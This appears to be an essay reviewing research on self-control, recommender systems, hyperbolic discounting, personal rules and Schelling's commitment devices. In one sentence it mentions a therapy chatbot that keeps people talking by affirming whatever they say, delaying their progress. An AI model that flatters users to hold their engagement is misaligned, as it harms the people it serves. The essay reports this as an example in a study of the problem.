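Allcott and colleagues offered another randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. They conclude that using these apps is habit-forming. An impulse to open one today therefore comes partly from earlier use, which the recommender helped cause. Using an economic model that includes this effect, they estimate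 that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total.

That estimate is less certain than the 22 minutes because it depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade. The participants had also volunteered, during the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys had guided them through choosing limits that matched their ideal use. A larger issue is that the 31% treats a person's earlier choice as the standard, since Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as using one's phone more than one would have chosen in advance. There is some independent support for this standard, as both groups reported that their actual use was closer to their ideal, and the paid group said they could concentrate better. But the changes in the paid group's happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance.

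An audit of Twitter suggests that engagement and considered preference do not always differ so much. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked the user whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

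Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets picked by the ranking to the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, however, they preferred the latest ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranking also favoured tweets that expressed more anger and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. So the idea that a feed follows a user's impulses against her better judgment fits the political tweets, but not the feed as a whole.

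Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person said she most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them from the engagement ranking, so a larger pool might have given a different result.

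In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults said they wanted politically diverse news from high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no preference for quality. These were different people answering different questions. Still, one person could easily favour variety when describing her ideal feed but favour her own political side when judging individual tweets. A company that wanted to follow her stated preference would then have to choose between the two.

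### Learning what the user would endorse

The simplest proposal is to ask people after a visit whether it was time well spent. Companies have far fewer survey answers than clicks, but Kleinberg and colleagues show how even a few could reveal what kind of content an app has. If long sessions get worse ratings than medium ones, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. A company could also suggest a break during a session. Users who are still interested will carry on, and those who leave at once were probably staying on impulse.

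In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) estimate both the lasting value of each item to the user, which they call enrichment, and its temptation. They assume that both affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards, but that enrichment matters more to the rating. Comparing ratings with choices therefore helps to separate the two. The assumption is plausible, but a recommender that relied on it would be wrong about someone who gives a solemn film five stars because she would like to be the kind of person who enjoys it.

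Recommending only the most enriching items doesn't work either. One member of the team once rented a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, kept it for four months and returned it unwatched. Suppose a documentary scores 10 for enrichment and 0 for temptation, a good drama 6 and 6, and scrolling on another app 2 and 9. A user who weights the two equally will choose scrolling over the documentary but the drama over scrolling, so the recommender should offer her the drama. This resembles the planner's decision to let the first doer overspend a little. Temptation counts in the recommendation only because it affects what she will watch.

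Users can also try to train the recommender themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose reflective system decides whether to start a video and whose impulsive system decides how long to keep watching. If tempting videos hold her for six minutes and better ones for two, she has to refuse the tempting ones more than two-thirds of the time before recommending the better ones will bring in more viewing time. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now for a better feed later, so only a sufficiently far-sighted user will persist. Shirali finds that adding a slightly burdensome signal, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces the foresight she needs. The model also covers chatbots, such as a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by affirming whatever they say and so delays their progress.

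Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a browser extension to take over most of this work. It asks people brief questions while they scroll through YouTube Shorts, then sends YouTube simulated viewing signals that match the answers and adds or removes videos directly. In a ten-day trial, its users wanted to see 49.3% of the videos in their feeds, against 20.3% for people who had to start the adjustments themselves. The trial had only 15 participants, all recruited at a university, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

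Asking people what they want has had mixed results elsewhere. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that people are better than recommender systems at predicting how they will rate things they have not yet seen. But in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants approved the preferences drawn from an interview with them but did not prefer the feeds built from those preferences. One reason was that the interview covered what they cared about but not how much each thing mattered relative to the others. Anyone who extrapolates a person's volition from a list of her values will face the same difficulty.

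### Choosing a side in advance

All these proposals try to serve the reflective system better. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat its preferences as the person's "actual" ones and the impulsive system's as an obstacle. One can object that this settles the conflict before any bargaining starts. Their welfare formula gives no weight to the impulsive system's enjoyment, and that system affects welfare only by wasting time.

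Some researchers who study AI assistants also put a user's long-term goal ahead of her immediate preference. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) includes a rubric that marks an assistant down for giving in to the preference at the goal's expense, either by offering easier alternatives that undermine the goal or by no longer pushing for difficult but necessary steps. An assistant would probably fail if it suggested smoking only at weekends to a woman who wants to have quit.

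Bargaining would produce a different result for the app user in the table. Suppose the impulsive system gains one unit from every video she watches after the reflective system is done. If there are *x* such videos, the reflective system's welfare is 4 − *x*. The disagreement point is easier to find than it was for the saver, because the reflective system can refuse to open the app, which leaves both systems with nothing. The Nash solution maximises *x*(4 − *x*), so *x* is 2. She watches four videos, two more than she would on reflection, and the reflective system has a welfare of 2. A company that maximised engagement would set *x* at 4, giving the impulsive system the whole benefit of the visit, while one that maximised reflective welfare would set it at 0.

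The model can't settle the moral question of whether an impulse has any claim to those two extra videos. The case for siding with the planner also applies to the reflective system, since only the reflective system compares the app with the rest of her evening. The impulsive system could not commit to stopping after the fourth video, so the company would have to enforce the bargain for her by keeping *p* at two-thirds.

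## The resolution-keeper: bargaining between present and later selves

Unlike the app user, a woman who resolves on her own to quit smoking has no company to enforce a bargain. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2012) argues that she can still strike a bargain with her later selves, and that willpower is mostly bargaining of this kind.

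In the models of the saver, one part of her has foresight and another has appetite. Ainslie's selves all want the same things and value them by the same formula, and they disagree only because they are at different distances in time from a reward. He objects to a fixed planner because the same motive can be the planner in one conflict and the doer in another. A person's wish for revenge is the doer when it conflicts with her longer-term interest in her friendships, but it is the planner when she has to restrain the urge to strike too soon.

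### Sixty dollars today or a hundred tomorrow

Suppose somebody offers her $60 today or $100 tomorrow. Standard economics assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same proportion of its value for every day of delay. Ainslie assumes hyperbolic discounting, in which

value = amount / (1 + *k* × delay)

The constant *k* measures impatience. Setting it at 1 per day keeps the arithmetic simple, though it makes her far more impatient than most people are about money. Today's $60 is worth 60 to her and tomorrow's $100 is worth 100/2 = 50, so she takes the $60. If she had considered the same pair ten days earlier, she would have valued the $60 at 60/11 = 5.5 and the $100 at 100/12 = 8.3, and planned to wait. Her preference for the smaller reward is temporary and begins only half a day before the $60 is due.

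Exponential discounting never produces such a reversal. If each day of delay halves a reward's value, $100 tomorrow is worth $50 today, and $60 today is worth more by a ratio of six to five. That ratio stays the same however far off the two rewards are, as long as they remain a day apart, so she would plan to take the $60 and then take it.

In a review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*, Scott-Kakures quotes a demonstration that Ainslie uses with audiences. More than half usually say they would rather have $100 now than $200 in three years, but nearly everyone prefers $200 in nine years to $100 in six. *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* (Ainslie and Monterosso, 2003) cites an experiment with cash awards in which more than 90% of participants switched to the larger, later award as both were delayed further. Pigeons' preferences shift in the same way, and some pigeons will peck a key in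 advance to remove the smaller reward from a later choice.

Adults making financial choices are less predictable. Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, reports that exponential discounting fits about half of them better. He presumes that these people discounted hyperbolically as children and have since learned to compensate. That may be true, but then a consistent adult can't count against the theory, so the theory has to depend more on the evidence from animals and children.

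*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published that article with responses from 26 commentators. In *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) saw no apparent disagreement among them that people discount future rewards hyperbolically. But Ross (2021), in *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, thought Ainslie had overemphasized such discounting, because animals seldom face choices that differ only in timing and much of what people learn to manage is uncertainty. Someone who takes the $60 may do so partly out of doubt that the $100 will ever come.

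### Four choices that stand or fall together

Now suppose that she will face the same choice four times, two days apart, and that her first decision settles all four. The early rewards arrive on days 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the late ones on days 1, 3, 5 and 7:

early: 60 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7) = 100.6

late: 100 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/8) = 104.2

She waits, though with only three choices the early rewards would still have been worth more, 92.0 to 91.7. Bundling helps because hyperbolic value falls steeply at first, then levels off. The first $60 gets a large premium for being immediate, while the later $60 rewards get hardly any for coming early. An exponential discounter would prefer the early rewards by six to five however many choices she bundled.

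Many economists prefer a simpler formula, in which any reward that isn't immediate loses a fixed share of its value at once and declines slowly after that. If the fixed share is half and the later decline is negligible, bundling two choices is enough to make waiting the better option, since $60 now and $60 later are worth 60 + 30 = 90, while two delayed payments of $100 are worth 50 + 50 = 100. A bundling effect therefore doesn't prove that discounting is hyperbolic. Ainslie answers that people are born discounting steeply and have to learn to discount slowly, and that the simpler formula assumes the patience it should explain.

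### A bargain between selves who never meet

Usually, of course, nothing makes her decide all four at once. From where she stands today, the best plan is to take the $60 now and wait on the other three occasions. These are the values to today's self of what she and her later selves might do:

| | Later selves wait | Later selves take the $60 |
|---|---|---|
| She waits today | 104.2 | 90.6 |
| She takes the $60 today | 114.2 | 100.6 |

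Whatever the other selves do, she gains 10 by taking the $60. But if every self reasons like this, she gets 100.6 when she could have had 104.2. The numbers have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, even though they would all do better if everyone cooperated than if everyone defected.

Two people who play this game repeatedly can cooperate because each can punish the other for cheating. A later self can't punish an earlier one, but in Ainslie's theory the prospect of losing confidence in herself deters the resolution-keeper instead. Her best evidence of what she will do in two days is what she does now. If she takes the $60, she will expect to take it next time as well, and once she expects the series to fail, she has no reason to make sacrifices for it.

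The selves agree on what Ainslie calls a personal rule, such as "always wait". If they don't agree, every self takes the early reward, and today's self values that outcome 3.6 less than the rule. Each self keeps the rule, breaks it, or claims that it doesn't apply today.

This is an odd bargain, because each self gains only from what later selves do. The rewards that earlier selves waited for are already in the past, so the last self has nothing to gain by waiting. If she knows that the fourth choice is the last, she will take the $60 then. The third self can foresee this and has no rule left to protect, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier self, including today's. The rule can hold only if the series has no known end, as with giving up smoking.

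On its own, waiting today leaves her 10 worse off. Having her later selves wait on all three remaining occasions is worth 13.6 more to her than having them take the $60. So waiting today is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that they will keep the rule by at least 10/13.6, or 74 percentage points. With nine later choices, an increase of 35 points would be enough.

Ainslie illustrates the point with a thought experiment from the psychologist John Monterosso. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She might as well smoke today. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, she might as well have a cigarette then too, since it will do her little harm. Abstaining seems worth the effort only if her future smoking is still in doubt, and Ainslie concludes that today's cigarette matters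 to her as a precedent.

### Bright lines and good excuses

If an indulgence matters only for the precedent it sets, one that sets no precedent does no harm. A recovering alcoholic may reason that a drink on New Year's Eve sets no precedent for the rest of the year. Ainslie points out that the same might be true of her birthday, a friend's birthday, and Saturdays. Each excuse is plausible by itself, but after several of them she no longer believes in her rule against drinking.

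A rule is easier to defend if it has a bright line, a boundary so obvious that no other would do as well. Not smoking at all has a bright line, but a moderate diet doesn't, because everybody has to eat something and one limit looks much like another. Ainslie thinks this is why most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics stop, while only 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off. The figures fit this explanation, though dieters also have to contend with hunger for the rest of their lives.

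Confidence in a rule seems to make it easier to keep. Ainslie cites studies in which Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath and flight attendants who never smoke on flights reported no urge to smoke at those times, though they had strong urges at others. This is a problem for the models of the saver in which greater temptation makes self-control harder. But these rules have the backing of a religious community or an airline, which a private resolution lacks. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, argue that the supposedly effortless cases are habits left over from earlier, effortful resolve.

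A lapse also does more damage than the indulgence itself because it reduces a person's confidence in herself. When experimenters gave alcoholic volunteers either alcoholic punch or an indistinguishable placebo, craving depended on whether the volunteers believed they had drunk alcohol, not on whether they had. The 2013 paper *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction*, which reports this result, compares a hopeless addict to a bankrupt person. The addict has broken so many promises to herself that she can't think of another she would believe. On this reading, Alcoholics Anonymous asks members to stay sober one day at a time because even someone with very little trust in herself can believe a promise that small.

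### Testing the theory

The bargaining account predicts that people will be more patient when one decision settles a whole series, and also when they see today's decision as a sign of later ones. The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested both predictions on students in a 2001 study, described in Bénabou and Tirole's *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004). Kirby and Guastello used auctions to find two sums of money for each student. The student preferred the smaller sum today to the larger in six days, but preferred the larger in 16 days to the smaller in ten. They then offered the choice again and told the students it would be repeated after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days.

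| What the students heard | Share who switched to the larger, later sum |
|---|---|
| They could choose afresh each time | 33% |
| They could choose afresh, but today's choice was the best indication of the others | 46% |
| Today's choice would settle all five | 84% |

The 84% is good evidence for bundling, and Kirby and Guastello found the same pattern with slices of pizza. Ainslie's claim about precedents depends more on the difference between 33% and 46%, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Bénabou and Tirole take the 33% as a sign that students linked their choices without prompting. But some students may simply have answered differently when asked again.

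Ainslie and Monterosso ran a bundling experiment on eight rats, which chose between a smaller amount of sugar water immediately and a larger amount three seconds later. When one choice fixed the reward for three trials in a row, all eight tolerated more delay than when they chose trial by trial. Rats presumably don't make resolutions, so the result supports the claim that bundling rewards makes waiting more attractive, but leaves open whether people bundle their own choices by treating each one as a precedent.

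The best evidence that choices act as precedents comes from a 2010 experiment by Andre Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, which Ainslie summarises. Students, half of them smokers, named the smallest sum they would accept in one day instead of a fixed sum in ten days. They then faced that choice four times, two weeks apart. Smokers became more patient when they had to decide for the whole series, and also when the experimenters only suggested that their current choice predicted the later ones. Non-smokers did not change in either case. Ainslie thinks they were already controlling themselves, but the result could also be read as a failure to find the effect in half the sample. In 2021 he conceded that such results "have not been dramatic".

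He also discussed an experiment in which 200 adults did long, boring tasks in two sessions a week apart. Two days before each session, they said how much they intended to do and how much they thought they would really do. Anyone who regarded the first session as a precedent should have expected it to change their second forecast, but the participants showed little awareness of this. Ainslie replies that nobody had told them to exercise self-control, so they probably didn't think of their plans as resolutions.

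Consumer researchers have proposed the opposite effect. Someone who sees today's breakfast as the first of many may feel freer to choose the unhealthy one, since she can do better tomorrow. She would be following the plan worth 114.2 in the table above. Ainslie's theory allows for this, but it doesn't predict who will see today as a precedent and who as an exception.

Other tests use separate people as stand-ins for separate selves. Monterosso and colleagues, for example, ran a prisoner's dilemma in which they gave players false feedback about each other's moves. *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction* says that the theory correctly predicts behaviour in such games. But the players can retaliate against each other, so the games are only a loose analogy for a woman bargaining with herself.

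Evidence from daily life is mixed too. According to *Willpower is overrated*, another of the 2021 commentaries, some studies found that people resisted temptation adequately, while another found that they succeeded fewer than half the times they tried. These studies may combine two methods that Ainslie distinguishes, namely resolve, which depends on precedents, and suppression, which means keeping one's attention off the temptation. Juan Pablo Bermúdez, in *Willpower needs tactical skill*, objects that this distinction doesn't explain how people pick the right method for the occasion.

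### Is a precedent a reason?

Even if people treat a lapse as a sign that they will lapse again, it may not give them a reason to resist. The philosopher Michael Bratman raised this objection to an earlier version of the theory. As Scott-Kakures explains it, someone who thinks "I abstained yesterday, so that's what I'll do today" is predicting her own behaviour from her record, as an observer might, rather than deliberating. The $60 and the $100 will be the same in two days whatever she does now. If her choice today is only evidence about the sort of person she is, waiting would improve the evidence without changing her.

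People do choose actions for what they indicate, not just for what they cause. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which George Quattrone and Amos Tversky led some people to believe that tolerating very cold water was a sign of a good heart condition, and others that it was a sign of a bad one. The first group kept their hands in the water longer and the second group took them out sooner, though doing so couldn't change the condition of their hearts. So Ainslie could be right about how people resist temptation even if Bratman is right that their reasoning is poor.

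Ainslie answers that a person's confidence in her resolution affects whether she keeps it. The self who chooses in two days will wait only if she expects to keep waiting in later choices, and if today's lapse has destroyed that expectation, she really will have less to gain by waiting. But a woman who already knows how impatient she is has no obvious reason to change her expectations after one lapse. She could forgive herself and start again tomorrow, and if she knows today that she will, she loses nothing by lapsing. Bénabou and Tirole cite this difficulty as a reason to build a different model, along with the fact that a repeated game among selves has infinitely many possible outcomes.

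In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a woman doesn't know how strong her will is, and she later remembers what she did better than how hard it was. Suppose the model runs for two days. Each morning she can smoke at once, which is worth 2 to her, or try to abstain. Trying and then giving in is worth 3, because some restraint is better than none. Holding out is worth 10, minus 4 for the discomfort of the craving. When the craving comes in the afternoon, that discomfort feels like 4 if she is strong-willed and 7.5 if she is weak-willed. Holding out brings 7 more in later benefits than giving in, so on the last day a strong-willed woman abstains and a weak-willed one smokes.

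She is also tempted in the mornings, when smoking at once feels like 4 but is worth only 2. On the second morning she will therefore try only if she thinks the chance that she is strong-willed is at least one in three. Suppose she starts out more confident than that but is weak-willed. If she gives in on the first afternoon and remembers it, she will conclude that she is weak and won't try the next day, so she will lose 1. Avoiding that loss raises the benefit of holding out to 7 + 1 = 8, more than the 7.5 of discomfort, so she holds out to protect her reputation with herself. If she were more likely than not to forget the lapse, the expected loss would add less than 0.5 to the benefit of holding out, and she would smoke. This may be why people behave better when they keep a written record of their lapses.

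In this account, today's choice does affect tomorrow's, because the person remembers it. That answers Bratman, but only for people who are unsure of their own willpower and can't recall how a past craving felt. A woman who knew herself perfectly would learn nothing about herself from remembering her choices, so she would have no reputation with herself to protect.

The philosopher Natalie Gold offers a reply that doesn't depend on ignorance. She treats the person as a team of selves over time. A team member can ask which combination of actions would be best for the team, then do her part. Waiting all four times brings in $400, more than any other combination, so each self waits, without needing to regard her choice as evidence of anything.

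It is less clear whether a tempted self can think this way. In *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, the volume that contains Gold's chapter, José Luis Bermúdez summarises Johanna Thoma's objection to the similar idea that sticking to a plan is rational if the plan is better for a person's successive selves. The selves would have to be unified enough to care about one another's resolutions, yet separate enough that the present self's preference doesn't simply win. Thoma sees no way for them to be both. Gold's team of selves seems open to the same objection, since a self who prefers the $60 must already think of herself as a member of the team before the $400 can influence her choice.

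### Rules that outgrow their purpose

Fear of setting a precedent can also make a rule too strict. Sometimes resisting isn't worth it, as when a host has prepared a special dessert or a runner faces a storm. A guest who was sure she would later recognise her excuse as genuine could eat the dessert and keep her self-respect. Bénabou and Tirole show that without that assurance, even a strong-willed guest may refuse the dessert for fear of looking weak to herself, and can end up with more restraint than she would have wanted in advance. They think this describes misers, workaholics and people with anorexia. In their model, it is more likely when someone starts with little confidence in her willpower.

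Ainslie and Monterosso add that rules work best on things that are easy to count. A person can check whether she has saved money more easily than whether she has spent an evening well, so she may become a miser without ever deciding that money matters most. She may also protect a rule by giving up on part of it, for instance by deciding that she can never stop eating doughnuts once she has started. And she has a motive not to notice her lapses, which is how money disappears despite a strict budget. Ainslie and Monterosso also suggest that an alcoholic who is very rigid when sober may be better off in the long run with occasional binges than with unbroken sobriety. That is speculation, but it illustrates how badly a rule can serve the interests it was meant to protect.

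Suppose the friend from the first example learns that the smoker has kept to smoking only at weekends for a year. This is good evidence that her successive selves can sustain that rule, though they might not have sustained a more ambitious one. It is weaker evidence that weekend smoking is what she wants. The woman choosing between $60 and $100 could, with the same preferences, settle into always waiting or never waiting, depending on what she came to expect of herself. Ainslie accepts that his theory can't derive a unique outcome from a person's incentives. If the friend took the smoker's rule as her volition, his view of what she wants would depend on her past luck with resolutions.

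A better candidate for what she wants is what she prefers from a distance. Ainslie and Monterosso treat a person's longest-range interest as a single interest, because her preferences between rewards stay the same as long as the rewards are remote. Ten days ahead, she always prefers the $100. This works because her selves differ only in how they discount delayed rewards, and it would not settle a conflict between selves who valued different things.

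Sometimes even the tempted self seems to agree with the distant view. The novelist John Cheever wrote in his journal that drink disgusted him and that he reached for the whiskey every noon. Scott-Kakures points out that a theory of how preferences change over time doesn't explain people who judge, as they drink, that they would do better to abstain, and that many philosophers are interested in such people. Ainslie regards that judgment as a failed bargaining move, a rule too weak to stop the drinking. If he is right, the friend can't treat it as the drinker's impartial judgment.

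She can also judge the rule from a distance. Ainslie and Monterosso warn that someone who relies on willpower may feel bound by a rule she thinks is against her best interests, because she is afraid of what will happen if she relaxes it. A dieter who never eats cake might wish, months ahead, that she could have some at her daughter's wedding, but refuse it on the day because she doesn't trust herself to stop at one exception. With the greater self-control that Yudkowsky's extrapolation would give her, she would trust herself and eat the cake.

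## The smoker: binding oneself against a later change of mind

The dieter refuses her daughter's wedding cake because she fears what one exception would lead to. She could instead ask a waiter to bring her a single slice and then clear the table, so that she wouldn't have to trust herself. Schelling, who had trouble giving up smoking, spent years studying such arrangements. In his account, two selves take turns controlling one person, and the one in charge now can act against the one who will take over later.

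### Two selves who take turns

As a boy, Schelling saw a film about an Antarctic expedition and resolved to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. A warm boy made that decision at bedtime, but the boy who woke in the night was too cold to fetch the blanket and resolved to put it back the next day. At the next bedtime the warm boy, who never had to feel the effects of his decision, was in charge again, and he always left the blanket off.

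The selves can also differ in how long they need to be in control. Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, calls one self "straight" and the other "wayward". The straight self may be in command most of the time, but the wayward one can ruin the plan in a few minutes. For example, a woman who wants to quit smoking has not quit if she still smokes for ten minutes a day.

In his 1982 lecture, Schelling defines his subject as time inconsistency that the person foresees. If she could make a final decision now, she would choose differently from how she knows she will choose later. Someone who doesn't expect a craving has no reason to prepare for it.

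This definition excludes ordinary changes of mood, like that of the traveller who books a room with a television. Schelling also sets aside character-building, religious conversion and education about the consequences of a habit. He does not think impatience explains every case. It would explain why someone furiously scratches his hives only if he discounted the future by something like 100% a minute. A man who resolves in December to run three miles before breakfast may just have forgotten how unpleasant running is, and not be far-sighted at all. Ainslie's curves, which rise steeply just before a reward, could explain the scratching but not the forgetful runner.

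### Ways to tie one's own hands

In *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, Schelling (1984) lists more than a dozen tactics. Most work in one of five ways, and each leaves the later self some means of escape.

| What she does in advance | Schelling's example | What her later self can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the option | Keep no liquor in the house | Go out and buy some |
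| Raise its price | Owe $100 to a political candidate she despises for any cigarette smoked without a day's notice | Pay, or smoke in secret |
| Hand over control | Let a friend hold her car keys | Plead with the friend |
| Impose a delay | Smoke only after three hours' notice | Give notice and wait |
| Draw a bright line | Allow no exceptions | Argue that today doesn't count |

The delay works because the selves alternate. Schelling imagines a device that causes pain when it detects nicotine in the blood, and that the smoker can switch off at three hours' notice. The wayward self must stay in control for all three hours, because the straight self needs only a moment to cancel the notice and make the wayward self start again. Schelling reports that some people use the same delay without a device. Knowing that they are never more than three hours from a cigarette keeps them from panicking,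 and they almost always withdraw the notice in time.

He learned the value of bright lines by trying a rule without one. For a while he allowed himself tobacco only after the evening meal, which led to tortured reasoning on Thanksgiving afternoon and on westward flights across the Atlantic, which prolonged the afternoon. He also ate a lot of token sandwiches on the way home from skiing so that he could smoke. He compares the problem to controlling nuclear weapons, which governments may find easier to ban from the battlefield altogether than to limit by careful rules.

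Deception works well on other people, but it is almost useless for binding oneself. A smoker might quit more comfortably if her doctor told her that the next cigarette would kill her, but she can't instruct the doctor to lie and then believe him. Self-imposed punishments are odd for a similar reason. A man who can't get out of bed tells himself that if he sleeps in, he won't let himself watch baseball on television. For the threat to work, he has to believe that he will be strong enough to leave the television off even if he is too weak to get up. Schelling tried this and found that it could work, though he couldn't quite explain why.

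### From the Cold War to cigarettes

Schelling worked out the logic of commitment long before he applied it to smokers. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) shows how a buyer can improve his position by making some of his own options worse. A house is worth $20,000 to him, and the seller, who knows this, might hold out for $19,000. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price he would gain less than $4,000 from the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. Once the seller understands this, he can accept $16,000 or keep the house.

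*Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) traces how the idea of commitment moved from governments to individuals. Schelling first developed it from his government work on negotiations over American foreign aid. After a summer in 1957 at the RAND Corporation, a centre of research on nuclear strategy, he extended it to military threats. He broke with the Nixon administration over the invasion of Cambodia in 1970, and in 1976 he joined a National Academy of Sciences committee on substance abuse, where he argued that people use strategies of commitment to govern their own behaviour. The economist Robert Strotz had already described consumers who "precommit" their later spending, but in Fontaine's view Schelling went further by applying the logic of military conflict to conflict within the individual.

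In both settings, a commitment changes what happens if the parties don't agree. The self who takes over at nine in the evening can smoke without anyone's consent if there is a packet in the drawer. But if the smoker threw the packet away at breakfast and the shops have shut, that self has to strike a deal to get a cigarette. Throwing the packet away moves what bargaining theory calls the disagreement point, so any later bargain would start from terms that favour the health-minded self. Often no bargain follows, because there is nothing left to settle.

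Schelling doubts that the selves could negotiate much, because they have no internal mediator. In a footnote he suggests, only as a conceptual possibility, that each self could hire a lawyer and the two lawyers could reach a deal and enforce it. In practice, the self who moves first decides how much the other can do.

The comparison with states is imperfect. The buyer's bet works only if the seller knows about it, because it has to change what the seller expects, whereas an empty cigarette drawer works even if the later self has forgotten who emptied it. Rival governments can also both make commitments, but within a person usually only one side does. Schelling credits this observation to the philosopher Jon Elster, who thought that planning ahead might give that side the better claim to be the authentic self. But the boy who planned to sleep without his blanket was also planning ahead, and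 it is not obvious that his plan should have prevailed.

One weakness of the buyer's commitment does carry over to the smoker's. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, which puts the buyer back where he started. The smoker who has made a friend promise to refuse her cigarettes can undo her commitment even more easily, by telling the friend that the promise no longer holds.

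### Do people want to be bound?

In 1980 Schelling guessed that most smokers would vote to put cigarettes permanently beyond their own reach, if anybody could do it reliably. Nobody can, but economists have offered people weaker commitments and observed who accepts. Schilbach, an economist at MIT, explains the usual interpretation of accepting to his students with a deal in which you pay a friend $100 if your homework isn't done by Friday evening. An exponential discounter has no self-control problem, and so no reason to take the deal. On this interpretation, anyone who takes it must have such a problem and be at least partly aware of it.

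Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a Philippine bank. A month later they offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked up savings until the client reached a date or savings goal they had picked. Of these, 202 (28.4%) opened one. After a year, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account, including those who declined, than in the control group.

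Some of those savers may have been protecting their money from someone else. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when the bank offered them the account. A woman whose husband might spend her savings has good reason to lock them away even if her own preferences never change.

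The closest test of Schelling's guess about smokers also took place in the Philippines. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account in which they deposited their own money for six months. They got it back if they then passed a urine test for nicotine, and otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% signed up. Smokers who received the offer were about three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. If all of it came from the people who signed up, the contract helped roughly a quarter of them to quit. Schelling was imagining a method that was certain to work, so the low take-up doesn't refute him, but it suggests that few smokers want to risk their own money on an attempt to quit that might fail.

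People who bind themselves this way can lose money. In another Philippine experiment, with 913 people on low incomes, the economist Anett John let clients design their own plan of regular deposits and choose the penalty for missing them. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted and lost money. She attributes the defaults to many clients choosing penalties too small to change their behaviour.

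The woman from the last section, who took $60 today because $100 tomorrow was worth only 50 to her, shows how this can happen. Suppose she has agreed in advance to pay a fine on the spot if she takes the $60. With a fine of $5, the early reward is still worth 55, so she takes it, pays, and ends up poorer than if she had never signed. A fine of $15 would reduce the early reward to 45, so she would wait for the $100 and pay nothing. The harsher contract is better for her, but someone who underestimates her impatience is likely to choose the milder one. In John's data, people who showed more awareness of their time inconsistency were less likely to sign up and less likely to default, which fits this account.

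People also seem to prefer commitments that can't cost them money. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails*, 27% of those offered John's instalment plan accepted it, compared with 42% of those offered an account that only restricted withdrawals.

Accepting a commitment may not even show a wish to be bound. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer, Stehr and colleagues (2022) offered 1,248 gym members contracts that rewarded them only if they went often enough, and others that rewarded them only if they stayed away enough. About half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less. Few people can have had a self-control problem in both directions, so many were probably confused, guessing or inclined to say yes. Information that made participants more aware of their time inconsistency reduced their demand for the contracts.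 The contracts did increase exercise, but Carrera and colleagues estimated that offering them made people worse off on balance.

Refusing a commitment is just as hard to interpret. As Laibson (2015) points out, even a person who understands her own present bias will commit only if that is worth more to her than leaving her later selves free to decide. Suppose a ban on smoking makes the smoker 3 units better off on each evening when she would otherwise have a cigarette she regretted, but 12 units worse off on each evening when she has a good reason to smoke, such as sitting up with a dying friend who wants one last cigarette in company. She should accept the ban only if evenings of the second kind make up less than a fifth of the total. If they are more common, she may turn it down even though she regrets most of her cigarettes.

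A person's signature on a contract is therefore fairly weak evidence of what she wants. The promise the smoker got from her friend is better evidence, because she thought of it herself and it is clear which way she wanted to be bound. But it doesn't settle what the friend should do when the smoker asks to be let off.

### Whom should the friend obey?

The law would be little help to the friend. A legally binding promise needs a recipient, who can always release the person who made it, so nobody can make an enforceable promise to herself. Schelling explains that an American who checks into a weight-loss camp can't authorise the management to keep her there once she asks to leave. She can bind herself by enlisting in the army, but only because the army has its own interest in holding her to the contract.

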